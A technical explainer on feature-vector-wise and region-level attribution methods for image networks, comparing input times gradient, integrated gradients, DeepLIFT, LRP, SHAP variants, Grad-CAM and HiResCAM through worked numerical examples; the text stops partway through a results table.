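# Feature-vector-wise and region-level attribution methods for image networks

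## What an attribution map scores

An attribution method takes a trained neural network, one image and one of the network's outputs, and returns a grid of scores for how much each part of the image contributed to that output. The grid is an attribution map, and people usually view it as a heatmap over the image. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, lists other names for it, including saliency map, sensitivity map and pixel attribution map.

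Attribution maps can help catch a classifier that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) mentions networks that predicted horses from a copyright watermark and pneumonia from metal tokens. A good map for the horse network would highlight the watermark and not the horse. Such a map is called faithful because it shows what the network used, whether or not that is where the object is.

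### From pixels to a grid of 49 cells

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters a network as a grid with three numbers in each cell, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer runs the same small learned detectors at every place in the grid below it and writes the results into a new grid, its *feature map*. One cell of a feature map is a *position*. The values of one detector across all positions form a *channel*, and all the channel values at one position form that position's *feature vector*. At the input layer a position is a pixel and its feature vector is its colour. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) pictures a layer's output as a cube, with positions along two axes and channels along the third, so that a feature vector is a column of the cube and a channel is a sheet. (Much of the literature says "feature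 map" for a single sheet, which does not help the beginner.)

Deeper feature maps have coarser grids and longer vectors. In ResNet-50, which *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced, a 224 by 224 image becomes a grid of 112 by 112 positions with 64 channels, then 56 by 56 with 256, 28 by 28 with 512, 14 by 14 with 1,024, and finally 7 by 7 with 2,048. The number of positions falls from 50,176 to 49, but the last feature map still holds two thirds as many numbers as the image, because each position has a vector of 2,048 values where a pixel had three.

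*Global average pooling* follows the last feature map. It averages each channel over all 49 positions, which discards the spatial layout. A final linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 *class scores*, one for each category. A softmax then converts these raw scores into probabilities. Attribution methods usually explain the raw score of one chosen class.

Most of these methods use the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the class score changes when one value in the network increases slightly and the other values in its layer stay fixed. One backward pass computes the gradient for every value in every layer. Each position therefore has a gradient vector the same length as its feature vector, with one entry per channel.

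The *receptive field* of a position in a deep layer is the part of the image that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculate its size by working backwards from a single position. If a layer has filters k cells wide and moves them s cells at a time, then a stretch of r cells in its output depends on s·r + (k − s) cells in its input. With two layers of three-cell-wide filters moved one cell at a time, a single output position depends on three cells in the second layer's input and five in the first's. For whole networks, they compute receptive fields of 212 pixels for the older VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50. The second figure is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so each of ResNet-50's 49 final positions can depend on every pixel.

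Stretching a 7 by 7 map over the photograph, as people routinely do, makes sense only because the pixels in a cell's theoretical receptive field don't all count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of pixels follows a Gaussian distribution and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one. Draelos and Carin therefore call the stretching acceptable, reasoning that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. The correspondence is still approximate, because a score on one of the 49 cells belongs to a feature vector that summarises a neighbourhood without sharp edges. The 32 by 32 block of pixels beneath the cell is only the conventional place to draw the score.

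The last term is the *baseline*, which many methods use to represent a pixel's absence when measuring its contribution. No value is obviously right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists zeros, the average training image, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image as options. Some methods that use a baseline also satisfy *completeness*, meaning that all the scores add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline.

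### What each score draws on

$A_p$ is the feature vector at position $p$, and $G_p$ is the gradient vector there. A *feature-vector-wise method* scores $p$ using $A_p$, $G_p$ and, if the method uses a baseline, the baseline value at $p$. The simplest example is input times gradient, which multiplies each channel value by its gradient and adds up the products. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and gradient-based SHAP compute the backward signal differently, but each position still has a separate signal.

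These scores are local only in a limited sense, because the gradient at a position $p$ depends on the rest of the network and, through it, on the rest of the image. But once the backward pass has computed a signal at every position, the methods do no further mixing across positions, so changing the signals at all the other positions would not change the score at $p$.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) fails that test. It averages each channel's gradient over all positions and applies the resulting weight to that channel everywhere, so the score of $p$ depends on $A_p$ and on the average of $G$ over the whole grid. Suppose a channel that responds to floppy ears has the value 2 at each of two positions, with a gradient of +3 at one and −1 at the other. Input times gradient gives this channel +6 at the first position and −2 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to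 +1 and gives it +2 at both. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) notes that this averaging treats a channel as equally relevant everywhere in the grid.

Grad-CAM scores positions. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) makes this explicit by rewriting Grad-CAM as a contribution assigned to the feature at each position. So calling Grad-CAM a "region-level" method cannot mean that it scores regions.

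Occlusion scores regions of an image. In the method Zeiler and Fergus described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a grey square covers part of the image, and the resulting drop in the classifier's output is the score for the whole covered patch. The method uses no gradients. The patches can be small, and *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) gives 5 by 5 and 10 by 10 pixels as common sizes.

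"Region-level" thus covers two different operations, averaging gradients across positions and removing a group of positions together. The shared term is partly justified, since Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM's maps look very similar to occlusion maps. But arguments about one operation do not carry over to the other. In the floppy-ear example, averaging turned evidence against the class into evidence for it. Occlusion has no channel weight to misapply, but it has other problems because it feeds the network pictures with grey squares in them.

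Some methods don't fit neatly into this scheme. Like Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole grid, but it finds that weight by switching the channel off and measuring the change in the output, not by averaging gradients. XRAI, which Sarpong and Commey describe as an aggregation layer over integrated gradients, reports one score per image region, but it computes that score by adding up pixel scores and dividing by the region's area, without removing the region.

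### Averaging over positions, not over channels

Accounts of Grad-CAM often misstate which average it takes. The method needs one weight per channel, which it gets by averaging the gradient over spatial positions. For ResNet-50's last feature map, this gives 2,048 weights. *Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning* (2022) correctly describes the weights as spatially averaged gradients, but its formula sums over the channel index and divides by the number of channels. On the same feature map, that would give 49 numbers, one for each position.

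The *Saliency Maps* chapter gives the correct Grad-CAM formula, which averages the gradient over width and height, but its text describes weighting each pixel of each feature map by the gradient. Taken literally, that is a different method, input times gradient at the last convolutional layer. The confusion may arise partly because Grad-CAM does sum over channels, after weighting them, to get one score at each position. Input times gradient has the same step.

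### Three choices that usually travel together

Anyone who makes an attribution map independently chooses what receives a score (a single position or a group), whether to average gradients over positions, and which layer to explain. The choice of layer is open because any layer can be treated as the input. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, treat everything below the chosen layer as fixed preprocessing and explain only the part of the network above it. A method applied at the input therefore has to explain the entire network, while a method applied at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has to explain only the pooling and one linear layer.

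Out of habit, researchers usually run feature-vector-wise methods at the input and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, where Selvaraju and colleagues expected the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail.

| Method | What receives a score | Gradient averaged over positions? | Usual layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | one position | no | input |
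| HiResCAM | one position | no | last convolutional |
| Grad-CAM | one position | yes | last convolutional |
| Occlusion | a group, removed together | uses no gradient | input |
| XRAI | a group, by adding pixel scores | no | input |

The familiar figure comparing integrated gradients with Grad-CAM therefore changes both the averaging and the layer, so a reader cannot tell which change made the maps differ. Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM helps separate the two. It multiplies each value by its own gradient and sums over channels, so it computes input times gradient, but its name, ancestry and usual layer come from the CAM family.

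The common labels for these methods do not separate the choice of layer from the way channels are weighted. Draelos and Carin divide methods by layer, into "input-level" and "output-level". *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares fifteen methods and finds that the CAM-based ones consistently give region-focused maps, while the gradient-based ones give more varied patterns. This comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, because the CAM group includes Layer-CAM, which does not pool gradients over positions. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues are more careful and treat channel weighting and layer choice as two design decisions.

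What an attribution map scores also depends on the layer. At the input, the map shows whether a pixel's colour mattered, while at a hidden layer it shows whether whatever the network detected at a position, such as a floppy ear, mattered. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* questions whether pixels are the right unit, since a pixel's meaning is entangled with that of its neighbours and changes with brightness and contrast.

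The same vocabulary applies to image networks without convolution. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied a transformer, an architecture first developed for text, directly to a sequence of image patches. A 224 by 224 image cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 patches (*Neural World Models for Computer Vision*, 2023), and the network turns each into one vector, called a token. A patch token is a feature vector, and the 196 tokens make a feature map of 14 by 14 positions. Receptive fields differ from those in a convolutional network because every token can use information from every other token from the first layer on. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) applies both kinds of scoring to a transformer of this kind. One of its methods scores each token by the inner product of the token's contribution with a gradient. Another blurs one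 superpixel (a small connected group of similar pixels) at a time and records the drop in the output.

These choices raise three practical questions. The first is whether the speckle often seen in feature-vector-wise maps at the input comes from the network, the method or the layer. The second is whether the detail in a map of 50,176 scores corresponds to anything the network used, and how much a map of 49 scores loses. The third is whether a method that beats another on some test does so because of its unit, its averaging or its layer.

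## Methods that score each position separately

Input times gradient (IxG) is the simplest feature-vector-wise method, and most of the others repair one of its faults. Let $x_i$ be a single value in the grid, meaning one channel at one position, and let $S$ be the score of the chosen class. IxG gives this value the score

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

and then sums over channels. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough.

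The product measures how much each input contributed to the output, which is what an attribution map is meant to show, while the gradient alone measures how sensitive the output is to each input. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a final capital equal to 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, show where the next dollar would earn most. But if the investments were 100,000 and 1,000 dollars, the first contributed 105,000 dollars to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

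Networks are not linear like this, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes two resulting errors in IxG. The first is saturation. Suppose an output equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero, so IxG scores both at zero, although the output would be 0 without them. The second is a jump in scores at thresholds. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common nonlinearity in image networks, passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU has a bias of −10, an input of 9.99 gives an output of zero and a score of zero. An input of 10.01 gives an output of 0.01 but a score of 10.01. The −10 that would balance this score comes from the bias, which no map displays.

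### Integrated gradients: averaging along a path

Integrated gradients deals with both faults by averaging the gradient over a range of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it along the straight line from a baseline $\bar{x}$ to the image $x$:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\,d\alpha$$

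In practice, one blends the image with the baseline at a series of strengths, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline. Sarpong and Commey give 20 to 300 blends as typical, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as IxG. In the saturation example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each input gets 0.5. In the threshold example, the input of 10.01 gets 0.01, which is its whole contribution to the output.

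Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ moves from 0 to 1, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\partial S/\partial x_i$. Integrating this rate over $\alpha$ shows that the attributions sum to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$. IxG does not guarantee completeness. For the function $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), it gives each input 1, so the attributions sum to 2 although the output is 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input one half.

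The same function shows how much the attribution depends on the baseline. When Sarpong and Commey move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the attribution changes from (½, ½) to (0, 1), because only the second input now differs from its baseline value. Similarly, with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however much the network relied on its being black. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs, since a curved path between the same two endpoints would give the same total but could divide it differently.

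### DeepLIFT: one pass instead of many

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed, aims at a similar result in a single backward pass. It runs the image and the baseline through the network and records the value of every unit in both runs. The backward pass then works as it does for gradients, with one change. Where ordinary backpropagation uses the slope of a nonlinearity $f$ at its current input $z$, DeepLIFT's *Rescale rule* uses the average slope between the baseline run and the image run:

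$$\frac{f(z) - f(\bar{z})}{z - \bar{z}}$$

The method multiplies these slopes and the network's weights along each path back to an input, then adds up the paths to get a multiplier for that input. The input's score is its multiplier times $x_i - \bar{x}_i$. In the saturation example, the input to the ReLU inside the network goes from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the average slope is ½ and each input again gets a score of 0.5.

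DeepLIFT's scores add up to the difference in output unless the network multiplies activations. Ancona and colleagues give the counterexample $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, where the scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference but DeepLIFT's do not. They found the problem in gated recurrent networks, but transformer attention layers also multiply activations.

DeepLIFT's speed has another price. Its scores can depend on how a network computes a function, not only on which function it computes. These two expressions have the same value for every input:

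$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT scores the inputs (1.5, −0.5) for the left-hand network and (2, −1) for the right-hand one, while integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT therefore lacks the property usually called *implementation invariance*. Sarpong and Commey's survey describes the Rescale rule as having this property, but the example shows that it does not. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods that lack it.

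### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older than DeepLIFT and needs no baseline image. It treats the class score as "relevance" at the output. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, layer by layer, until all of it reaches the layer being explained. LRP has several rules for how a unit divides its relevance.

Write $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ for what unit $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $z_j$ for the total that unit $j$ receives. The *epsilon rule* divides in proportion to the contributions:

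$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero. The *z-plus rule* counts only the positive contributions, $z_{ij}^+ = \max(0, z_{ij})$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

The *gamma rule* lies between them. It keeps the negative contributions but gives the positive ones extra weight, which for non-negative inputs amounts to

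$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} (z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

Suppose a unit with relevance 4 receives contributions of 6, 2 and −4. The epsilon rule (with a negligible $\varepsilon$) gives these inputs relevances of 6, 2 and −4, the z-plus rule gives 3, 1 and 0, and the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$ gives 4, 1.33 and −1.33. All three conserve the total, but under the epsilon rule one input gets more relevance than the unit itself has, and another gets a negative score of the same magnitude as the unit's relevance. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, warn that the epsilon rule can give noisy scores in very deep networks, and describe as established practice a mixture that uses z-plus in the convolutional layers and epsilon in the dense ones. This mixture reduces the noise by discarding evidence against the class,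 and the result depends on the choice of rules.

LRP takes one backward pass. It can be incomplete because, when the total $z_j$ includes a bias, part of the relevance goes to the bias and never reaches an input. The $\varepsilon$ term absorbs a little more. Sarpong and Commey call LRP complete by construction, which is true of the ideal rule. Ancona and colleagues guarantee completeness for the epsilon rule only in networks that have no biases and whose nonlinearities output zero for an input of zero.

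### One backward pass with different slopes

The methods in this family are described in different terms but run almost the same computation. Ancona and colleagues proved that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT are both ordinary backpropagation with the derivative at each nonlinearity replaced by another number.

| Method | Slope at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication by |
|---|---|---|
| IxG | $f'(z)$ | $x$ |
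| Epsilon-LRP | $f(z)/z$ | $x$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $(f(z)-f(\bar z))/(z-\bar z)$ | $x-\bar x$ |
| Integrated gradients | $f'(z)$, with the whole gradient averaged over the path | $x-\bar x$ |

The proof for LRP starts at the output unit, which has relevance $f(z)$. The epsilon rule gives input $i$ the share $x_iw_i/z$ of that relevance, so the input receives $x_i \cdot w_i \cdot f(z)/z$, its value times its weight times a slope. Repeating the step in each lower layer multiplies in another weight and another slope, as the chain rule does.

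For a ReLU, $f(z)/z$ and the derivative are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, epsilon-LRP is therefore the same as IxG, apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. Sarpong and Commey add the condition that the network has no biases, which is needed if the rule leaves the bias out of the total $z_j$, as their version does. Ancona and colleagues include the bias in $z_j$, so the equality holds with or without biases. A comparison that treats IxG and epsilon-LRP as separate methods on a ReLU network may be counting one method twice.

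The two differ for other nonlinearities. A sigmoid equals 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the true slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP produced no meaningful maps on networks with sigmoid or softplus units, because a few features received nearly all the attribution.

DeepLIFT with a zero baseline equals epsilon-LRP under the stricter conditions that the network has no biases and its nonlinearities map zero to zero. Every unit is then zero in the baseline run, so the two slopes in the table are equal. If the nonlinearities are also all ReLUs, integrated gradients gives the same result. Scaling the image towards black scales every $z$ in such a network by the same factor, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path. The gradient therefore stays constant, and its average equals the gradient at the image. In these networks, IxG, epsilon-LRP,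 DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give the same attributions, and IxG is complete.

The biases therefore make integrated gradients and DeepLIFT differ from IxG in ordinary ReLU networks. The two methods usually differ little from each other. DeepLIFT averages the slope at each nonlinearity and then multiplies the averages, while integrated gradients multiplies the slopes first and then averages the product, which can give a different result. Ancona and colleagues still found DeepLIFT a good approximation of integrated gradients in most of their tests, with the closest match on simple networks.

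### GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both require the user to pick a baseline. GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP use many baselines instead of one, and are named after the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. If the inputs are switched from their baseline values to their real ones one at a time, each can be credited with the change in output at its step. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that, for a given definition of a missing input, only this division satisfies three conditions: the scores add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score does not fall if its contribution grows or stays the same in every context.

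Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of inputs. This is infeasible for an image with 50,176 pixels, so image methods approximate the values or use far fewer, larger inputs, such as image segments.

GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from a set of reference images:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x},\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x})\big)\right]$$

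Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, treat it as another name for *expected gradients*. The change is meant to stop any single colour from standing for absence, so that a black pixel can receive a nonzero score. Completeness now means that the scores add up to the output minus the *mean* output over the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains, though a finite sample only approximates this. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, report that the computation required is proportional to the number of path steps times the number of baselines. A variant that needs less computation draws a single random $\alpha$ with each baseline, which the formula permits.

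DeepSHAP adapts DeepLIFT in the same way that GradientSHAP adapts integrated gradients. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the version in the widely used shap software package averages DeepLIFT scores over reference samples, with one backward pass for each sample. The scores again sum to the output minus the mean reference output, with the same exception as DeepLIFT for multiplied activations. Lundberg and Lee originally proposed computing exact Shapley values for each small component of the network and chaining them together with DeepLIFT's multipliers.

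The link to Shapley values is looser than the methods' names suggest. Lundberg and Lee state that DeepLIFT approximates their values if the inputs are independent and the network is linear, but neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent on one another. Gevaert and colleagues also found that DeepSHAP did no better than plain DeepLIFT on some datasets, despite the extra computation.

### Two neighbours and a maximum

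The function max(a, b), with a = 4, b = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both, illustrates what the approximations miss. Max-pooling layers in image networks apply the same operation, keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values.

Near (4, 3) the output equals a, so the gradient is (1, 0) and IxG gives (4, 0). Integrated gradients follows the path (4α, 3α). Because a is larger than b at every point after the start, the average gradient is also (1, 0) and the scores are again (4, 0). DeepLIFT and epsilon-LRP give the same scores if the network computes the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b), which has no bias.

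The Shapley values average over the two orders in which a and b can be added. Adding a first raises the output from 0 to 4, and b then adds nothing. Adding b first raises the output from 0 to 3, and a then adds 1. The averages are 2.5 for a and 1.5 for b.

Both answers add up to 4, so we cannot use completeness to choose between them. (The example is also a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's statement that IxG is complete only for linear functions.) We cannot choose by removing inputs either. Removing a lowers the output by 1, removing b lowers it by 0, and removing both lowers it by 4. No pair of scores matches all three changes, because one number per input cannot also show that a and b could substitute for each other. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that none of the methods they studied correctly predicts the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs unless the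 model behaves linearly.

The gradient methods give all the credit to the larger value, however small its lead. If b is raised to 3.99, they still give (4, 0), while the Shapley values become (2.005, 1.995). If b is raised to 4.01, the gradient methods give (0, 4.01). On a map, two neighbouring cells that carried almost the same evidence can therefore appear as one bright cell and one blank cell.

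The flip also shows that these scores are only partly local. The score of a fell from 4 to 0 because its neighbour grew, even though the value of a didn't change.

Several repairs soften the all-or-nothing result, and averaging over baselines helps a little. From the baseline (0, 2), b is larger than a for the first two thirds of the path, and integrated gradients gives (1.33, 0.67). Averaging this with the (4, 0) from the baseline (0, 0) gives (2.67, 0.33). These scores sum to 3, which is the output of 4 minus the mean baseline output of 1. But GradientSHAP with only the zero baseline returns (4, 0), so it does not in general compute Shapley values.

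Shrikumar and colleagues found the same problem with the minimum of two inputs, where the Rescale rule credits only the smaller. Their alternative, the *RevealCancel rule*, averages the effects of the positive and negative contributions to a nonlinearity over the two orders in which they can be added. Applied to b + ReLU(a − b), it gives exactly (2.5, 1.5). Lundberg and Lee's component-wise DeepSHAP would give the same result, since they supply a fast formula for the Shapley values of a maximum. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a rougher method for its maps of positions. It divides the gradient of each max-pooling unit among the inputs in proportion to their activations, because giving the whole gradient to the largest input added noise and checkerboard patterns to the maps.

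### Scores at a hidden layer

Since any layer can serve as the input, $x$ in these formulas can also be a feature map. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the network can be cut at a given layer only if the chosen units suffice to compute the output. A layer in the middle of a ResNet-50 residual block doesn't meet this condition, because a shortcut carries information around it, but the network can be cut at the end of a block.

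Methods that need a baseline can use the feature map that the lower layers compute from a baseline image. For integrated gradients, the path can then be a straight line between the two feature maps or the series of feature maps produced by blending the two images, which is a different path. *Conductance*, which Sarpong and Commey describe, keeps the path in image space and credits each hidden unit with the change that flows through it. The scores of a layer's units still add up to the full difference in output.

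IxG at a hidden layer produces an array of products, one for every channel at every position:

$$E_{k,p} = A_{k,p}\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{k,p}}$$

Here $A_{k,p}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $p$. In an extension of the earlier example, the floppy-ear channel has products of +6 and −2 at two positions, and a snout channel has products of −1 and +3 at the same two positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Score of the channel |
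|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Snout | −1 | +3 | +2 |
| Score of the position | +5 | +1 | total +6 |

Adding down the columns gives the attribution map, a score for each position. Adding along the rows gives a score for each channel, which measures how much a detector contributed but not where. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* builds displays of both kinds from this product of activation and gradient, and calls both sums extremely lossy. In the table, neither sum shows that the ear evidence at position 2 counted against the class. Keeping every cell avoids the loss but leaves tens of thousands of numbers to inspect.

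The choice of method matters less as the cut moves up, because the differences between methods come from the nonlinear layers above it. At the last feature map of ResNet-50, only pooling and a linear layer remain, so the gradient for channel $k$ is its class weight divided by 49 at every position and for every image. IxG (here identical to HiResCAM), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, epsilon-LRP and exact Shapley values therefore give the same scores if the baseline is a feature map of zeros.

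Some applications need channel scores more than a heatmap. Dreyer and colleagues treat each channel as a concept, such as feathers, redness or water in pictures of flamingos. They compute every channel's relevance for each training image of a class, normally by summing LRP scores over positions, and then group the resulting vectors into a few typical patterns, or *prototypes*. A new picture that the network classifies as a flamingo can then stand out because water contributed more than usual and redness less.

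This work requires a signed contribution from each unit, and Dreyer and colleagues reject Grad-CAM because it only locates features in the image. Grad-CAM's channel weights can't be used instead, because they are sensitivities, like the 1.05 and 10 in the investment example, not contributions. Dreyer and colleagues also exclude SHAP, saying that it needs many forward passes with altered inputs. That objection applies to the versions of SHAP that perturb the input, but not to GradientSHAP or DeepSHAP.

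One of their tests also checks the theory, though it wasn't designed to. It used the channel scores to sort images into eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of terrier. Average activations scored 24.8% on VGG-16, 41.6% on ResNet-18 and 36.1% on EfficientNet-B0. Epsilon-LRP scored 56.4%, 66.5% and 71.3%, and IxG scored 56.2%, 66.3% and 50.8%. The last two methods are almost level on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, which use ReLUs, as expected from the proof by Ancona and colleagues. They differ by about 20 points on EfficientNet-B0, which uses a smoother nonlinearity for which $f(z)/z$ and $f'(z)$ are no longer equal.

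## What averaging the gradient over positions does

Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight. This idea comes from class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2016 for one kind of network, in which a channel counts equally at every position. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks where this may not be true.

### CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

CAM works on networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Let $A_{k,p}$ be the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, $N$ the number of positions, and $w_k$ the weight that the linear layer gives to channel $k$ for the chosen class. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

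$$S = \sum_k w_k \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_p A_{k,p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \sum_k w_k A_{k,p}$$

Swapping the two sums splits the score into one term per position. These terms, without the factor $1/N$, are the CAM map:

$$L^{\text{CAM}}_p = \sum_k w_k A_{k,p}$$

A network with a different ending has no $w_k$ to read off, so a CAM user has to replace the ending and retrain, which can cost accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues list a classification error of 30.38% for the ordinary VGG-16 and 33.40% for the version rebuilt for CAM. Grad-CAM avoids retraining by computing a substitute for $w_k$ from the gradients:

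$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{k,p}}, \qquad L^{\text{Grad-CAM}}_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_{k,p}\Big)$$

HiResCAM leaves out the average:

$$L^{\text{HiResCAM}}_p = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A_{k,p}}\, A_{k,p}$$

People usually apply a ReLU to this map too before displaying it, which hides the evidence against the class. The examples below show the maps before the ReLU.

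Suppose one channel has values (4, 1) at two positions, and the score is three times the first value minus the second, which is 11. The gradient is (3, −1). HiResCAM multiplies the values by the gradient at each position and gives (12, −1), the two terms of the score. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 1 before multiplying and gives (4, 1), so it marks the second position as raising the score when it actually lowers it. The final ReLU doesn't correct this error because it only removes negative values, and the map has none.

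Several scores produce this same Grad-CAM map. If the score is the sum of the two values, the average gradient is again 1 and (4, 1) is correct. If the score is three times the second value minus the first, HiResCAM gives (−4, 3), but Grad-CAM still gives (4, 1), which is highest at the position that lowers the score. If the gradients are 3 and −3, they average to zero, so the channel disappears from the Grad-CAM map even though it adds 9 to the score.

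Draelos and Carin note that a channel's contribution to a Grad-CAM map always has the same relative sizes across positions as the channel itself, and that Grad-CAM can only keep all of the channel's signs or flip them all.

### Where the proofs hold

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact at the last convolutional layer if a single fully connected layer follows. Such a layer has a separate weight for every channel at every position:

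$$S = \sum_p \sum_k w_{k,p} A_{k,p} + b$$

The gradient with respect to $A_{k,p}$ is $w_{k,p}$, so HiResCAM's value at $p$ is $p$'s contribution to the sum, and the map adds up to $S - b$. Grad-CAM replaces a channel's $N$ weights with their mean, as in the example.

The proof uses these terms to define which locations the network used. When Draelos and Carin later measure how far each map is from those locations, HiResCAM's distance is therefore zero by construction, and only Grad-CAM's distance is a finding. The guarantee also applies to positions in the last feature map, not to pixels.

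When global average pooling is followed by a linear layer, $w_{k,p} = w_k/N$ at every position. Averaging over positions then changes nothing, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k w_k A_{k,p}$. This is CAM's map divided by $N$, and rescaling the map for display removes that constant.

ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore produce the same map at the last feature map of ResNet-50, and the floppy-ear channel could not have gradients of +3 and −1 there. To get different maps in their experiments, Draelos and Carin had to use versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

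For all other networks, such as VGG-16 with its three fully connected layers, neither method has a guarantee. HiResCAM is IxG at the chosen layer, so saturation and biases can distort its scores too. It still assigns zero to any position that the network's score does not depend on, because the gradient there is zero, whereas Grad-CAM can assign such a position a nonzero value.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

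Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network to test this. They took a variant of VGG-16 whose last feature map has 14 by 14 positions, and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first dense layer. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. After training, the network classified 66.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

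They then made 200 images, each showing two animals of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the dead zone. Half were composites of two photographs and half came from an image generator. For each map, they divided the norm (the square root of the sum of squared scores) in the dead zone by the norm of the whole map. A uniform map would score about 49%.

| Method | Composites | Generated images |
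|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
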